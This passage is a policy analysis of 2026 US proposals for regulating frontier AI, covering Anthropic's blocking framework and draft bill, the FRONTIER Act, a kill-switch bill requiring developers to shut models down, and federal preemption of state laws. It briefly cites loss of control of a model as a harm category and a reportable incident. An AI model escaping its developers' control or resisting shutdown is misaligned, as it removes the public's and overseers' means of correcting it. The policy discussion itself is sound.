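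They also disagree about whether governments will have enough experts to use the information. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises this worry about the leading House bill. A shortage of experts weakens the case for both disclosure and blocking, but it weakens the case for blocking more, because an office that misreads a report wastes some time, while one that wrongly blocks a model may delay a medicine or lose in court.

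The last disagreement is over whether a government can block dangerous models when nobody agrees how much danger is too much. This is the hardest objection to Anthropic's position, and the company has given two different answers to it.

### Blocking without an agreed threshold

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic described several possible ways to give an agency this power. The most developed ties intervention to four violations:

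1. The developer did not complete or publish a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own risk assessment or the evaluator found that its models, as deployed and with safeguards active, pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm".

If one of these occurs, the agency can seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also suggests options to prevent abuse of these powers. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, with a fast track or a temporary order when danger is imminent. It might also have to treat equally capable models alike, and it could act only on the listed violations, not on its own estimate of the risk.

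The first three violations are a good answer to the objection. An official doesn't need to know how dangerous a model is to check whether an evaluator got access to it. Punishing these violations with a ban on releasing the next model gives a developer much more reason to disclose properly than a fine of $1 million would. The ban is also proportionate, because a company with a safe model can end it by supplying the missing report.

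The fourth violation still depends on a threshold, because somebody has to decide what "significant" means. Suppose five qualified evaluators examine a model and agree that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. Two consider that significant and three do not. If the agency assigns one of them at random, which Anthropic suggests to prevent companies from shopping around for an evaluator, the chance of a violation is 40%. If the agency assigns three and follows the majority, the chance is 30%. If it acts whenever any of the three objects, the chance is 90%. Whoever writes the rule for combining the evaluators' opinions is therefore implicitly setting a threshold.

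The limit on discretion has another drawback. An agency that learned of an active plot to use a model would have to persuade the evaluator before it could block the model. A developer also has a reason to avoid the word "significant" in its own report, since using it could get its model blocked.

The four violations also do not clearly cover a report whose evidence is too weak for its conclusions. METR found that Anthropic's first risk report did not adequately support one of its conclusions, but this would not clearly be a violation unless the agency argued that an inadequate report was not complete "as required". Legislators could add a fifth violation for reports whose evidence does not support their conclusions. An evaluator can judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion without a risk threshold, and the developer can correct the report by producing better evidence or admitting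 a higher risk.

Anthropic's second answer is a draft bill that it shared with members of Congress in the autumn. The draft states a level of harm instead of relying on violations, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses a similar idea but has a cabinet member make the decision. The table shows the House bill as introduced in July.

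| Proposal | What has to happen before a block | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | One of the four violations | The agency or, in one version, a court at the agency's request |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | The commerce secretary, with review by a court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |

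The draft bill is clearer about severity but doesn't specify a probability. Almost any model that can write working cyberattacks poses some foreseeable risk of $1 billion in damage, so a judge would have to decide how likely the damage must be. Judges already make similar decisions when they hear evidence from both sides and issue injunctions against threatened harm without a numerical limit. But the first few judgments would set the country's threshold for AI risk, and they might come in an emergency.

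The FRONTIER Act adds a standard for routine assessments. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would need a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their safeguards are acceptable, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could allow a great deal of risk. Suppose a model brings $10 billion in benefits a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass if the yearly probability of catastrophe were below 1%. By comparison, the loosest limit in the survey that Koessler and colleagues cited, for industrial accidents that kill 1,000 people, was 1 in a million. The people harmed may also not be the ones who benefit.

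The bill's emergency procedure has better protections. Under the text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the secretary must explain each order in writing and state what would end it. A temporary order lasts at most 45 days and a final order at most 90, and the secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. At a hearing, the secretary has to justify the order. An order can cover internal use and new models that the developer trains largely on the blocked model's outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by making a close copy. Short orders suit an uncertain threshold because a mistake in either direction does not last long.

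The EU already has a comparable power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require further safeguards if its evaluation of a model raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well such a power works without a numerical risk threshold.

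### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three major frontier AI proposals before it. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Of the three bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest about releases, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the administration's approach is less hands-off than the accord alone implies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety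 Legislation*, 2026), and then a discussion draft. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, was introduced in July, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It would require developers to be able to slow down or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The shutdown requirement revives one of the main duties in the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

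None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and the president can veto any that pass. Bills from the old Congress lapse in January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Crowell & Moring (2026) sees openings for bipartisan legislation in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

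### Whether federal law will override the states

For now, the state laws are the only American statutes that require frontier developers to disclose their safety practices. The technology industry has sought federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, for more than a year. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can implicitly override a law like Colorado's. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to erase state laws.

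The administration has also lobbied legislators directly. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to a Senate leader, and it died in the state Senate after passing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in a primary and plans to bring the bill back.

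There is a good case for a single national rule on catastrophic risk, since a disaster would cross state lines and few states can afford a team of AI experts. At the panel Keith covered, Fiefia himself said the federal government should handle these risks, while states keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, likewise presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

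Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that the two sponsors had released a draft that would override state laws for three years. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing such an override. The sponsors introduced their bill in July. Its summary gives no time limit, but the bill covers only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would override existing laws, although the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

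In November, Trahan proposed to change this limit so that the federal law would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Under Anthropic's framework, preemption would be acceptable only if the federal law were at least as strong as the framework's own proposals, and only for the specific functions that Congress took over. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, so the states' protection would depend mainly on how strong the federal duties were.

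A federal floor would remove most of the risk that a weak federal law displaces stronger state laws, but courts would need a way to decide which law is stronger. The July bill is stricter than California's SB 53 on incident reporting. It would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Judging by its summary, it would also cover a loss of control that injures nobody, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable. But a state law might have a longer deadline and a wider definition of an incident, or protect more whistleblowers while imposing smaller fines. Congress could avoid years of litigation by requiring courts to compare the laws one duty at a time, so that a state would lose its weaker deadline but keep its stronger protections.
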